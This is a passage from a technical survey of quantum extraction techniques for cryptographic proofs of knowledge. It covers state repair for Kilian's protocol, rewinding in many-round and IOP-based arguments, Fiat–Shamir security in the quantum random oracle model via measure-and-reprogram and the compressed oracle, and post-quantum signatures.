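2. The prover computes the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge, which determines the positions it will read.
4. The prover sends the symbols at these positions, together with the hash values that link them to the root.

The verifier accepts if the hash values are consistent with the root and the symbols pass the PCP check. For a billion-bit PCP and a hash function with 256-bit outputs, opening one position takes about 30 hash values, or 960 bytes. If the verifier reads 50 positions, the response is under 50 kilobytes, while the PCP is 125 megabytes.

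The extractor has to recover the whole PCP from these small pieces. Against a classical prover, it starts with a blank string, asks random challenges from the same saved state and fills in the positions that each acceptable response opens. Two different symbols for the same position would reveal a collision in the hash function, so the responses practically always agree. Chiesa and colleagues give

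k = 6ℓ · log(2|Σ|)

as a sufficient number of acceptable responses, where ℓ is the length of the PCP and |Σ| is the number of symbols in its alphabet. For a billion bits, that is about eight billion responses.

A counting argument explains the formula. If the prover succeeds with probability ε, collecting k acceptable responses takes about k/ε random challenges, and the recovered string passes the PCP check on the k challenges that the prover answered acceptably. Any fixed string that passes the check with probability below ε/2 passes, on average, fewer than k/2 of the k/ε challenges, and its chance of passing k of them is at most e^(−k/6), which equals (2|Σ|)^(−ℓ). There are |Σ|^ℓ strings, so the chance that any such string passes k challenges is at most 2^(−ℓ). The recovered string therefore almost certainly passes the check with probability at least ε/2, which is impossible for a false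 statement if the PCP is sound enough.

The argument needs random challenges, not just different ones, because many different challenges could all query the same small part of the PCP. Kilian's protocol therefore does not have k-special soundness for any feasible k.

If each response opens 50 positions, the extractor would need at least 20 million responses to see a billion positions, even if no position were opened twice. Unruh's lemma gives a useful guarantee only for far fewer responses.

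### Restoring a state with an imaginary test

Chiesa and colleagues begin by supposing that the extractor has a measurement that no real extractor can perform. Let |ψ⟩ be the prover's state after the commitment. The measurement, called Equals, tests whether the current state is |ψ⟩. If the outcome is yes, the state after the measurement is |ψ⟩.

The extractor applies P_c, the yes-or-no test of whether the prover answers challenge c acceptably, and this disturbs the state. It then alternates Equals and P_c until Equals gives yes. For a single qubit, a drawing shows why this works. The drawing has two perpendicular axes, labelled Start and Not-start, and a second perpendicular pair, labelled Pass and Fail, rotated against the first. Equals moves the state to Start or Not-start, and P_c moves it to Pass or Fail. The probability of each move is the squared cosine of the angle between the old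 direction and the new one.

The angle between Start and Pass is the same as the angle between Not-start and Fail. If p is its squared cosine, each measurement therefore agrees with the one before it with probability p, counting yes after yes and no after no as agreement. The extractor starts in |ψ⟩, which counts as a yes. The first Equals after the disturbance gives no if exactly one of the two measurements disagrees with its predecessor, which has probability 2p(1−p). From then on, each further pair of measurements ends the procedure with the same probability, 2p(1−p). The chance that the state is still not restored after 2T measurements is therefore

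2p(1−p) · (1 − 2p(1−p))^(T−1),

which is below 1/T for every p.

For p = 0.1, the chance that the state is still unrestored is 0.18 after one pair of measurements and about 0.004 after twenty pairs. A very small p makes a failed restoration rare but slow to correct, and the two effects cancel. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the procedure takes four measurements on average, including the one that caused the damage. Marriott and Watrous used alternating measurements of this kind in 2005 to estimate p.

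### Jordan's lemma

A real prover has many qubits, so its states do not fit on a flat drawing. Jordan's lemma, a nineteenth-century result in geometry, reduces the general case to the flat one. It applies to any two yes-or-no measurements that each give the same result when repeated immediately. For any such pair, the space of states splits into planes and lines, all at right angles to each other, and neither measurement moves a state from one of these parts to another. Within each plane, the two measurements behave as in the drawing, each with its own pair of axes. The angle between the pairs can differ from plane to plane, so each plane j has its own agreement probability p_j.

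A general state is a superposition of components in many planes. Measuring which plane the state is in would not affect the outcomes of either test, so the outcomes have the same probabilities as if the plane had been measured at the start. In that case, plane j is chosen with probability equal to the state's weight there, and p_j applies throughout. For example, a state spread equally over two planes with agreement probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 acts like one of two biased coins, chosen at random and then kept, rather than like a fair coin. The bound of 1/T holds in every plane, so it also holds for the average.

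### Restoring only the success probability

Nobody knows how to perform Equals efficiently for an unknown state. But the extractor only needs a state from which the prover still answers random challenges about as often as from |ψ⟩, even if the state is very different in other respects. Chiesa and colleagues call returning to such a state "state repair".

To replace Equals, the extractor needs a test for a high success probability. It can build one from A, the average of the tests P_c in the proof of Unruh's lemma. A multiplies each state of a suitable basis by a number. These states are the eigenstates of A, and each number, called an eigenvalue, is the success probability of its eigenstate. Every other state is a superposition of eigenstates, and its success probability is the weighted average of their eigenvalues.

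Chiesa and colleagues define an equivalent operator E on a larger system, which also contains a register for the challenge:

E = S · P · S.

S projects onto the states in which the register holds an equal superposition of all challenges. P projects onto the states in which the prover gives an acceptable answer to whatever challenge the register holds. When the register is in the equal superposition, E acts on the prover's state exactly as A does.

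The threshold test asks whether the state lies among the eigenstates whose eigenvalue is at least some chosen value. Suppose that the prover succeeds with probability ε and that the threshold is ε/2. The test then gives yes with probability at least ε/2, because with less weight above the threshold the average could not reach ε. After a yes, only eigenstates above the threshold remain, so the new state has a success probability of at least ε/2. The extractor can now question the prover in a loop:

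1. Apply the threshold test once, and give up if the outcome is no.
2. Choose a random challenge c and apply P_c. If the prover passes, read its response and keep it.
3. Repair the state by alternating the threshold test and P_c until the threshold test gives yes.
4. Return to step 2 with a new challenge.

Jordan's lemma applies to the threshold test and P_c just as it did to Equals and P_c, so a repair takes only a few measurements on average. Every pass through the loop starts from a state above the threshold, so it yields a response with probability at least ε/2. If the protocol is collapsing and the repair is an efficient computation, reading the response in step 2 does not noticeably affect the repair.

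Repair helps the prover whose state degrades as it answers challenges. With a million possible challenges and ε = 0.1, the prover's starting state |0⟩ is almost exactly an eigenstate with eigenvalue 0.1, and all the other eigenvalues are below one in a million. The repair step returns the state to that eigenstate after each trial. Over 100 trials, the expected number of successes is 0.56 without repair and about 10 with it, the same as for a classical prover.

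### Estimating the success probability by counting

The threshold test must also be efficient, and alternating measurements make this possible. The extractor puts the challenge register in the equal superposition, then alternates between P, which tests whether the prover passes, and S, which tests whether the register is still in the equal superposition. In the plane that contains an eigenstate with success probability p_j, consecutive outcomes agree with probability p_j, so the share of agreements in a long series estimates p_j. For p_j = 0.25 and 1,000 measurements, there will be about 250 agreements, with a standard deviation of about 14.

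The series has to end with S giving yes, because only then is the prover's state separate from the challenge register again. If the last outcome is no, the extractor keeps measuring, which could take very long when p_j is close to 0 or 1. Chiesa and colleagues avoid this by adding two dummy challenges to the superposition, each with a quarter of the weight. One always counts as a pass and the other always counts as a failure. The measured probability then always lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and the extractor rescales it at the end. Each further pair of measurements gives yes with probability at least 3/8, so the chance that twenty pairs are not enough is below one in ten thousand.

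An eigenstate exactly at the threshold always passes the exact threshold test, but it passes the estimated one only about half the time. Repeating the estimate can also give a different answer, whereas Jordan's lemma requires measurements that give the same result when repeated.

Chiesa and colleagues therefore run the whole estimation without reading the individual outcomes, which they store in extra qubits. They read only whether the final estimate is in the desired range, and then run the estimation backwards. Repeating this measurement gives the same result, but the result is meaningful only if the extra qubits start out blank, and repeated measurements can leave them in other states. So they change P_c to also check that these qubits are blank. Proving that the repaired state then has the right success probability is the most technical part of their paper.

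In the final version, the extractor estimates the success probability before each challenge, instead of using a fixed threshold, and afterward repairs the state until the estimate is close to that value again. Each round may lose some accuracy, so the extractor sets its precision according to the planned number of rounds. From a single copy of the state of a prover with success probability ε, it then obtains an average of at least n(ε − η) acceptable responses to n random challenges. The error η can be any positive number, and the running time is polynomial in n and 1/η. With ε = 0.1, η = 0.01 and 1,000 challenges, the average is at least 90 acceptable responses.

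### What the theorems guarantee

Kilian's protocol is secure against quantum provers when built from any PCP and any collapsing hash function. If the PCP is a proof of knowledge, the protocol is an argument of knowledge. Collapsing hash functions exist if learning with errors is hard, so the same assumption gives succinct arguments for all of NP. Earlier security proofs for succinct arguments against quantum provers relied on an idealised hash function or on assumptions that are not falsifiable, meaning no experiment could settle whether an attack has broken them.

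Chiesa and colleagues show that any collapsing sigma protocol with k-special soundness has a knowledge error of order k/C, which matches the classical (k−1)/C up to a constant factor. For k = 2, they state the sharper result mentioned earlier, that extraction works for ε just above 1/C.

At C = 100 and ε = 0.05, where Unruh's bound guarantees nothing, the new extractor finds a witness with probability at least a constant times 0.05, though the theorem does not give the constant. A sketch of a simpler general proof has explicit constants but requires ε above 4k/C, which is 0.08 here. Above that threshold, the extraction probability is at least ε/8, or about 0.011 for ε = 0.09. The improvement matters most for large challenge sets. With 2¹²⁸ challenges, Unruh's bound leaves a knowledge error of 2⁻⁶⁴, and the new method reduces it to the order of 2⁻¹²⁸.

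The extractor needs a lower bound on ε, which it can find by running the prover many times from the beginning if the prover starts from ordinary data. This is impossible if the prover starts from an unknown quantum state, and in general the extractor can then be used only once.

Unruh's extractor sends the prover ordinary challenges, but this extractor must send all challenges in superposition to estimate the success probability. Vidick and Zhang also used such challenges to extract a quantum state, but here they are needed even though the witness is an ordinary string. The extractor can send them because it runs the prover's program itself. Someone who can only exchange classical messages with a quantum prover cannot use the method.

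Chiesa and colleagues could not determine whether Kilian's protocol needs a collapsing hash function or only a collision-resistant one, but they suspect that collision resistance is not enough. Black-box constructions based on work by Ambainis and colleagues give collision-resistant hash functions whose outputs a quantum party can open to any short prefix it chooses. An ordinary Merkle tree seems to block an attack using these functions, because the attacker would have to choose half of a hash input, which is longer than the prefix it controls. The attack works on a modified tree in which each node also hashes a long auxiliary string.

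### Protocols with many rounds

Kilian's protocol has only one round in which the extractor must rewind. Bulletproofs, a family of succinct arguments, have many. In the versions based on lattices, the witness is a vector x with small entries that satisfies Ax = y for a public matrix A and vector y. Each round halves the problem. The prover splits A into A₀ and A₁ and x into x₀ and x₁, and the verifier sends a challenge c. Both sides then continue with the matrix cA₀ + A₁, for which the prover's new witness is x₀ + cx₁. Multiplying out gives

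(cA₀ + A₁)(x₀ + cx₁) = A₁x₀ + c·y + c²·A₀x₁.

The prover sends A₁x₀ and A₀x₁ before it sees c, so the verifier can compute the right-hand side. After 20 rounds, a witness with about a million entries has shrunk to one entry, which the prover sends. The right-hand side has three terms, so responses to three different challenges are enough to recover the vector from before the round.

A classical extractor collects a tree of transcripts with three branches at every level. Lai, Malavolta and Spooner (2022), in *Quantum Rewinding for Many-Round Protocols*, explain that this fails against a quantum prover because the tree records which challenges the prover answered, and reading this record can disturb the prover detectably. At each level, their extractor immediately combines the three responses into the vector they came from instead of keeping the tree. The collapsing property makes reading that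 vector undetectable, and they prove this property under a form of the learning with errors assumption.

The extractor must also be able to undo a whole search through the lower levels, so that search needs a fixed length. Cutting off each level after 3/ε attempts would be too slow, since with ε = 0.01 and 20 levels it could take 300²⁰ runs, or about 10⁴⁹. Lai and colleagues' extractor instead estimates the prover's success probability after each new challenge and goes down a level only if that probability is high enough. State repair undoes the damage from the estimates. The extractor then needs to go down only three times from each point, which yields 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, final responses. The method requires a protocol whose responses can be combined level by level, and extracting a general tree of transcripts from a quantum prover remained an open problem.

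Known PCPs take so much computation that nobody uses Kilian's protocol in practice. Practical systems use interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends several long messages one after another and the verifier reads a few positions of each. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues proved in *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024) that committing to each message with a collapsing scheme gives an argument that is secure against quantum provers. The commitments increase a cheating prover's chance of success by only a negligible amount. Their proof replaces the commitments with full messages one round at a time, so each step rewinds the prover in a single round. The result is a quantum prover for the underlying interactive proof that succeeds almost as often as the original one.

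The extractor may miss a position that the prover later opens, and the classical proof that this is unlikely does not carry over to quantum provers. A classical prover has the same chance of opening a given position in every run, so a position that never appeared in T runs is unlikely to appear in the next one. State repair preserves a quantum prover's total success probability but not its chance of opening any particular position, so a repaired prover could begin to open positions it had avoided. The new proof instead uses the fact that a message of length ℓ has only ℓ positions, so at most ℓ runs can open a position for the first time. If the extractor stops at a random point among T runs, the next run opens a new position with probability at most ℓ/T. For a million positions and a billion runs, this bound is one in a thousand.

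The most efficient argument that follows from this result has a prover whose work grows linearly, and it depends on a collapsing hash function that can be computed in linear time. A candidate exists, but it is not known whether it is collapsing. The proof also does not preserve the prover's state the way Lombardi and colleagues did for Kilian's protocol, and it is unclear how to add this without changing the protocol.

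### Proofs made of quantum states

Gunn and colleagues built a quantum version of Kilian's protocol. The proof may be a quantum state, and the prover commits to it using Gunn and colleagues' commitment scheme for quantum states. The protocol needs three messages instead of four, and its assumptions may be weaker than the existence of one-way functions. The extractor cannot copy the pieces of the quantum state it has to collect, so it takes each piece out of the prover's response and puts a blank one in its place. The commitment's binding property makes this swap undetectable.

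State repair is impossible here because once the extractor has removed a piece of the proof, the prover can no longer answer challenges about that piece, and no measurement can restore its old success probability. Gunn and colleagues developed a different rewinding method for a prover that loses part of its proof with each answer. Their protocol covers all of NP. It would also cover QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, if every problem in QMA has a quantum proof that can be checked by measuring a few qubits, but this conjecture is unproved.

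### Parallel repetition and what a repaired state retains

Running n copies of a protocol in parallel is a common way to reduce the chance that a prover cheats successfully without adding rounds. This chance always falls exponentially with n for proofs, but it may not fall at all for arguments, as Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in 1997 with four-message protocols in which the verifier keeps some of its random choices secret. In *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, Huang and Kalai (2025) proved that a quantum prover's chance falls exponentially if the verifier sends only random strings, or if the protocol has three messages, even when the verifier keeps some choices secret.

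The proof turns a prover that passes all n copies into one that passes a single copy. The new prover places the real verifier's challenge in one of the n copies at random, chooses the other challenges itself and runs the old prover. If the old prover then seems unlikely to succeed, the new prover rewinds it and chooses different challenges for the other copies, keeping the real verifier's challenge the same.

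State repair alone is not enough here, because the repaired state may still contain information about earlier challenges. It could succeed on random challenges almost as often as before and yet fail whenever the real verifier's challenge appears again, since that challenge is only a small fraction of the possibilities. Huang and Kalai therefore use a technique called flooding, in which they also ask the prover many dummy questions during repair. The prover's memory cannot record them all, so the state retains almost nothing about any particular question.

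The number of dummy questions depends on the number of qubits in the prover's memory, so the proof must assume a known limit on the prover's size. Huang and Kalai left open whether this assumption is necessary. The proof also needs several copies of the prover's starting state. Their bound on cheating weakens as the protocol gets longer. For protocols in which the verifier sends only random strings, the exponent is proportional to n/m², where n is the number of copies of the protocol run in parallel and m is the number of messages. A ten-message protocol may therefore need about a hundred times as many parallel copies as it would without the m² factor. Chung and Pass had removed the dependence on m for classical provers, but their argument uses a rule about relative entropy whose direct quantum version is false. Because of the 1997 counterexamples, longer protocols in which the verifier has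 secrets must be changed before they are repeated in parallel, and no theorem yet covers the changed protocols against quantum provers.

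## Extraction without rewinding in the quantum random oracle model

Most of the extractors described so far run the prover several times, and against a quantum prover they have to limit or repair the damage to its state between runs. One run can be enough if the prover needs a hash function to build its proof, because an extractor that supplies the hash values may find the witness among the inputs the prover asks it to hash. Cryptographers call this straight-line extraction and study it in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which a hash function H is uniformly random and the only way to learn H(x) is to query an imaginary party, the random oracle.

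### The Fiat–Shamir transformation

The Fiat–Shamir transformation turns a sigma protocol into a single-message proof. The prover computes its commitment a and uses the hash of a and the statement, written H(a) for short, as the challenge c. It then computes the response z and sends a and z. Anyone can recompute c and check the transcript. To sign a document, the signer uses a secret key as the witness and adds the document to the input of H.

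Unlike the transcript of a live conversation, a Fiat–Shamir proof convinces third parties, because the prover has to fix the commitment a before it can learn the challenge c. But the prover can try many commitments in private. In the graph protocol with 20 parallel copies, a prover without a witness can guess the 20 challenge bits, prepare matching commitments, compute the hash, and try again if the hash doesn't match its guess. It gets an accepting proof after about a million attempts. With q queries and C possible challenges, this attack succeeds with probability about q/C, so C must be far larger than the number of hashes anyone can compute.

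A classical extractor simulates the random oracle. It runs the prover, records the query for H(a), rewinds the prover to that query and gives a new random answer c′. If the prover again produces an accepting proof with the same a, special soundness yields the witness. The forking lemma shows that this happens often enough.

Unruh (2015), in *Non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs in the quantum random oracle model*, compares this with a construction by Fischlin that needs no rewinding. In simplified form, Fischlin's prover must find an accepting transcript whose hash ends in b zeros. For b = 10 this takes about a thousand attempts, all of which appear in the extractor's list of queries. The full construction ensures that two of the listed transcripts have the same commitment but different challenges.

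### Queries in superposition

A hash function's code is public, so a quantum prover can run it on a superposition of inputs. The quantum random oracle model therefore allows queries that attach H(x) to each input x in a superposition. A single query can involve every possible input, so there is no list of queried inputs for an extractor to read.

Measuring the query would produce one definite input, but the prover may notice. Suppose it prepares an equal superposition of N inputs, makes a query, repeats the query to erase the answers, and tests whether its register is back in the original state. The test always succeeds without interference, but it succeeds with probability 1/N if one of the queries was measured.

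An extractor for Fiat–Shamir proofs faces both this problem and the problem of rewinding. Unruh's earlier method lets the extractor read a response that the commitment and challenge determine. But here the extractor would also have to read the commitment and challenge themselves, and doing so may reveal much more about the prover's state. Ambainis and colleagues had also built black boxes relative to which both Fiat–Shamir and Fischlin's construction are insecure in general.

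Don, Fehr and colleagues (2019), in *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model*, expected typical schemes to remain secure despite the missing proof. But Don (2018), in *Post-quantum Security of Fiat-Shamir Signatures*, reports that without a proof, entrants in a competition for new signature schemes held by the US standards institute NIST had to add safeguards to their Fiat–Shamir designs, which in some cases roughly tripled the amount of data.

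### Unruh's transformation

Unruh's construction has the prover include hashes of its responses in the proof, so that an extractor can recover the responses from the hashes. It uses two hash functions, G and H, and the outputs of G are as long as its inputs.

1. The prover makes t commitments. For each one, it picks m different challenges and computes all m responses.
2. It hashes every response with G.
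3. It hashes the statement, the commitments, the challenges and all the G-values with H. The result selects one challenge for each commitment.
4. It sends everything that it hashed in step 3, along with the selected responses.

A prover with only one acceptable response per commitment passes only if H selects that response every time. For m = 2 and t = 128, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

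To extract a witness, the extractor replaces G with a random polynomial of degree at most 2q − 1 over a finite field, where q is the number of queries the prover makes. The polynomial's values at any 2q points are random and independent, and Zhandry had shown that q quantum queries cannot distinguish such a function from a fully random one. Unless the polynomial is constant, which happens with negligible probability, it takes any given value at no more than 2q − 1 points. The extractor can therefore find every input that could have produced each G-value and check which ones are acceptable responses. Two acceptable responses for the same commitment give the witness. The extractor reads only the finished proof, so it does not need to measure a query or rewind the prover. Its running time grows with the square of q.

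This trick does not rescue Fischlin's construction. Fischlin's extractor needs the failed attempts, and their hashes do not appear in the proof.

Unruh's transformation makes the proof longer. The prover can omit the hashes of the responses it reveals, because the verifier can recompute them. With m = 2 and t = 128, the proof then contains 128 commitments, 128 responses and 128 hashes, each hash as long as a response. If the protocol has only two challenges, a Fiat–Shamir proof also needs 128 parallel copies, so Unruh's transformation adds only the 128 hashes. If the challenge set is huge, a Fiat–Shamir proof needs only one commitment and one response. With one-kilobyte responses, Unruh's proof then needs 256 kilobytes for responses and hashes, while the Fiat–Shamir proof needs one kilobyte for its response.

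### Measuring one query and changing the oracle

In their 2019 paper, Don and colleagues proved a general theorem for the original Fiat–Shamir transformation. Their method, measure-and-reprogram, turns a prover that produces Fiat–Shamir proofs into one that can talk to a live verifier:

1. Pick one of the prover's q queries, or its final output, at random and measure the input. With luck, this is the commitment a that the prover will use in its proof.
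2. Send a to the verifier and receive a random challenge c.
3. Change the oracle so that H(a) = c. Toss a coin to decide whether the change takes effect with the measured query or only with the next one.
4. Let the prover finish, and send its response to the verifier.

The measurement disturbs the prover only to a limited extent. Don, Fehr and Majenz (2020) give a short proof of this in *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0*, which also explains the coin toss. For fixed a and c, they compare a run in which H(a) = c from the start with a run in which H never changes. Switching one query at a time turns one run into the other. Each switch affects only the part of the query whose input is a, and it adds two vectors to the calculation. This part gets the old answer in one vector and the new answer in the other, and the two vectors correspond to the two results of the coin toss.

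The successful part of the first run is therefore a sum of 2q + 1 vectors, two for each query and one for the unchanged run. (Signs do not matter here.) The squared length of a sum of n vectors is at most n² times the average of their squared lengths. If the Fiat–Shamir prover succeeds with probability ε, the live prover succeeds with probability at least

ε/(2q + 1)².

The loss is a factor of 9 for one query, about four million for a thousand queries, and about 2⁸² for 2⁴⁰ queries. Liu and Zhandry independently proved a similar theorem at about the same time, with a loss of order q⁹, or 2³⁶⁰ for 2⁴⁰ queries.

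Some loss is unavoidable because a quantum prover can use Grover's algorithm to speed up its private search through imitated transcripts for one whose challenge equals H(a). Don and colleagues show that this attack succeeds with probability at least q²/C if C is large enough compared with q. With 2²⁵⁶ challenges and 2²⁰ queries, that is 2⁻²¹⁶, compared with about 2⁻²³⁶ for a classical search and 2⁻²⁵⁶ for a single live attempt. So no general theorem can improve on the factor (2q + 1)² by much more than a factor of four. But the attack exploits only the size of the challenge set, which a designer can increase. It does not show that an attacker gains a factor of q² against the mathematical problem that protects the witness, although the theorem allows for that loss there too.

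Dagdelen, Fischlin and Gagliardoni had earlier claimed that nobody could prove Fiat–Shamir to be a quantum proof of knowledge. According to the 2019 paper, their result covers only extractors that are not allowed to measure the prover's queries. They imposed this restriction because they believed that measuring the queries would disturb the prover uncontrollably.

For protocols with n challenges, the loss grows to order q²ⁿ, and Don and colleagues show that this is best possible in general, up to a factor that depends only on n. The loss is tolerable for two or three challenges. For an argument with twenty challenges, such as the lattice-based Bulletproofs of the previous section, the loss for 2⁴⁰ queries would exceed 2¹⁵⁰⁰.

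Measure-and-reprogram produces an interactive prover, not a witness. Extracting a witness still requires running an interactive extractor on that prover, subject to the extractor's own conditions and losses. With Unruh's extractor, the probability of obtaining a witness falls to the order of ε³/q⁶.

### The compressed oracle

In 2019, Zhandry found a way to record quantum queries. The simplest case is a random oracle with a single possible input and a one-bit output. A classical oracle would toss a coin once and answer every query with the result. Zhandry's oracle instead holds a qubit in the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Measuring this qubit at the start would give an ordinary random bit. *On the Compressed-Oracle Technique, and Post-Quantum Security of Proofs of Sequential Work* (2020) explains that the prover cannot notice if nobody measures it, because the measurement commutes with the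 queries, meaning that it makes no difference which comes first.

The prover can make its query so that the answer appears as a sign. Its state stays the same if the output is 0 and changes sign if the output is 1. This turns the oracle's qubit from |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. These states are orthogonal, so a measurement can tell them apart with certainty and detect the query. Repeating the query undoes it and returns the qubit to |+⟩, which erases the record. A prover that tests for disturbance by undoing its own queries therefore finds none.

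*Deniable Encryption in a Quantum World* (2021) describes the general case with one such qubit for each input. It finds that after q queries, the system is in a superposition of branches, each with at most q qubits in the state |−⟩. These are the qubits for the inputs that the prover has asked about. The compressed oracle stores only these entries, so the record stays short even if the function has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (2026) restates Zhandry's theorem that no quantum algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can distinguish this oracle from an ordinary random one.

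Normally a prover writes the answer into a register instead of receiving it as a sign. Such a query is a superposition of one that leaves a mark in the record and one that does not, so the record is not fully reliable. In *Efficient NIZKs and Signatures from Commit-and-Open Protocols in the QROM*, Don, Fehr and colleagues (2022) calculate that if the prover has obtained y = H(x) and H has N possible outputs, measuring the record gives the value y for the input x with probability (1 − 1/N)². This is 1/4 for one-bit outputs, 0.992 for 8-bit outputs, and within 2⁻²⁵⁴ of 1 for 256-bit outputs.

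### Reading the witness from the record

The compressed oracle gives a straight-line extractor for commit-and-open protocols, in which the prover seals several messages and opens those that the challenge selects. The three-colouring protocol is of this type if the prover makes the seals with the hash function. So is the version of the graph protocol in which the prover seals both τ and τ∘π. With 128 parallel copies of that version, a Fiat–Shamir prover makes 256 seals, hashes them together with the 128 shuffled graphs, and opens one seal in each copy according to the resulting 128 bits. The extractor works as follows:

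1. Run the prover once, answering its queries with the compressed oracle.
2. When the prover has output its proof, measure the record.
3. Look up all 256 seals in the record and read the permutations inside them.
4. Find a copy in which both permutations are valid, and combine them into the witness.

The extractor needs permutations that the prover never opened, so the proof must show that the record contains them. Suppose that no copy has two valid permutations in the record. Then the prover can answer at most one of the 2¹²⁸ challenges from the record. If the prover hashed the seals after making them, the hash selects that challenge with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If it hashed the seals first and looked for contents later, a later query must return a value already in use as a seal. Each query does so with probability at most qℓ/2ⁿ, where ℓ is the number of seals and n is the number of output bits.

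This argument is classical, but a framework by Chung, Fehr, Huang and Liao converts such estimates into bounds for quantum provers. In the quantum case amplitudes add up over the queries, so the bound grows with q² instead of q. The proof must also cover queries that remove an entry from the record. For 2⁴⁰ queries and 256-bit hashes, the bound for this example is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the extractor finds a witness almost every time the prover produces an accepting proof. The definition also requires that extraction leave the prover's output, including any quantum state it keeps, nearly the same as with an ordinary random oracle.

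Chailloux tried to prove this earlier, but the first attempt had a flaw that could not be repaired, and a later version relies on an unproven assumption. Before the 2022 paper, the best results for these protocols used a live prover as an intermediate step and lost a factor of order q². The next table shows the chance of obtaining a witness when ε = 1/2 and there are 2⁴⁰ queries, ignoring constant factors.

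| Method | Chance of obtaining a witness |
|---|---|
| Measure-and-reprogram, then Unruh's rewinding | 2⁻²⁴³ |
| Measure-and-reprogram, then straight-line extraction from the live prover | 2⁻⁸¹ |
| Straight-line extraction from the Fiat–Shamir proof | about 1/2 |

The same approach works when the prover seals its messages with a Merkle tree. It also improves Unruh's transformation, which amounts to sealing every response with G and then applying Fiat–Shamir. Don and colleagues use the approach to show that G's outputs can be shorter than the responses. In the example with one-kilobyte responses, 32-byte hashes reduce the 256 kilobytes to about 132.

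Kilian's succinct argument can also become a single message in this way. The extractor starts from the root of the Merkle tree, looks up the pair of values that hashes to it, and works down to the symbols of the long proof. Chiesa and colleagues point out that security against quantum provers in this model already follows from work by Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner in 2019. The extractor needs only one run, whereas in the interactive version it needs state repair and may need billions of responses. However, the proof treats the hash function as a random oracle instead of assuming only that it is collapsing.

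Researchers are still refining the tools for following a chain of hashes backwards. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) considers two random oracles, where the first's output helps determine the second's input. It proves a strengthened lemma that an entry in the second oracle's record implies a matching entry in the first's.

### Choosing between the three methods

No method is best for every protocol, since each gives up something in scope, proof length or tightness.

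| | Unruh's transformation | Fiat–Shamir, measure-and-reprogram | Fiat–Shamir, compressed oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols covered | Sigma protocols with special soundness | Sigma protocols that are quantum proofs of knowledge | Commit-and-open protocols with a form of special soundness |
| Proof contains | t commitments and tm responses or hashes of responses | One commitment and one response | The seals (or a Merkle root) and the opened messages |
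| Runs of the prover | One | As many as the interactive extractor needs | One |
| Loss in success probability | Negligible | Factor (2q + 1)², then the interactive extractor's loss | Small subtracted term |

### Post-quantum signatures

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, comes from Dilithium, a lattice-based Fiat–Shamir scheme. Its response is calculated from the secret key and random values rather than by opening commitments, so the straight-line extractor for commit-and-open protocols does not apply. The relevant general theorem is measure-and-reprogram, which requires the underlying sigma protocol to be a quantum proof of knowledge.

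Lattice-based schemes lack strict soundness, so the 2019 paper used a property similar to collapsing instead. It only conjectured that Dilithium's protocol has this property. Liu and Zhandry later proved a variant of the conjecture. Together with results by Unruh and by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner on attackers who have already seen signatures, their proof supports Dilithium's basic design.

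A bound of order ε³/q⁶ is too loose to justify particular key sizes. If an attacker always forged a signature with 2⁴⁰ hash queries, the proof would give an algorithm that solves the underlying problem with probability of only about 2⁻²⁴⁰, which would not contradict any realistic estimate of the problem's difficulty. Justifying the key sizes in use requires either tighter proofs under other assumptions or estimates of how much computation the best known attacks need.

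The security bound is better for Picnic, a NIST competition candidate with a commit-and-open sigma protocol. Earlier proofs for its third version turned a forger with success probability ε into an algorithm that breaks the underlying problem with probability at most ε⁵/q¹⁰. The 2022 result raises this to ε, minus small terms, without changing the signatures.

### Real hash functions are not random oracles

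All of these results replace a real hash function with a random one, and the replacement can fail. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with any real hash function. Such a scheme reveals its secret to anyone who submits a short program that predicts the hash function's output. The published code of a real hash function is such a program, but none exists for a random function. Don and colleagues call such counterexamples artificial and note that schemes with proofs in this model tend to resist all known attacks. That record is empirical evidence and doesn't prove security with any particular hash function.

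The model matters even more for extraction. A real prover computes SHA-3 itself, so there is no separate party whose record an extractor could read. The prover could also mix this computation with its other work. The straight-line extractor is therefore a tool for the security proof and does not give a general way to get a witness out of a real quantum computer.

Some constructions avoid random oracles. Bartusek and colleagues observe that non-interactive zero-knowledge arguments of knowledge for NP follow from learning with errors if all parties share a uniformly random string. Non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs need some setup like this, except for easy problems, and are generally less efficient than interactive ones.

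The same 2025 paper also studies a more refined idealisation, the quantum pseudorandom oracle. This oracle gives out a scrambled label for the key of a pseudorandom function and lets anyone with the label evaluate the function. Unlike a random oracle, it is based on a function with an actual program, which other parts of a construction can use. In practice, the function would be SHA-3 with a key. Users would then have the key itself instead of a scrambled label, so this model also relies on a heuristic judgement about how the hash function behaves.

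## Provers that can answer one challenge but not two

Unruh's extractor relies on strict soundness, and later extractors rely on the collapsing property. In 2014, Ambainis and colleagues showed that quantum extractors need such a condition in general. They described a world with special black boxes, called oracles, in which a quantum prover can answer any one challenge but no efficient algorithm can get a second answer from it.

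### The pick-one trick

For a fixed commitment, let S be the set of all pairs of a challenge and an acceptable response to it. The dishonest prover starts with |Ψ⟩, an equal superposition of the pairs in S. Measuring |Ψ⟩ would be no more useful than being given one random pair from S, so the prover also has a black box that reverses the sign of |Ψ⟩ and leaves every state perpendicular to it unchanged.

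With this black box, the prover can run a version of Grover's search inside S. Suppose that there are four challenges, each with equally many acceptable responses, and that the verifier sends challenge 3:

1. At the start, the pairs for each challenge together have amplitude 1/2.
2. The prover reverses the sign of all pairs with challenge 3. The four amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2.
3. The prover applies the black box. Apart from an overall sign that has no effect, this replaces each amplitude by twice the average minus that amplitude. The average is 1/4, so the new amplitudes are 0, 0, 1 and 0.
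4. The prover measures the state, gets a pair with challenge 3 and sends the response.

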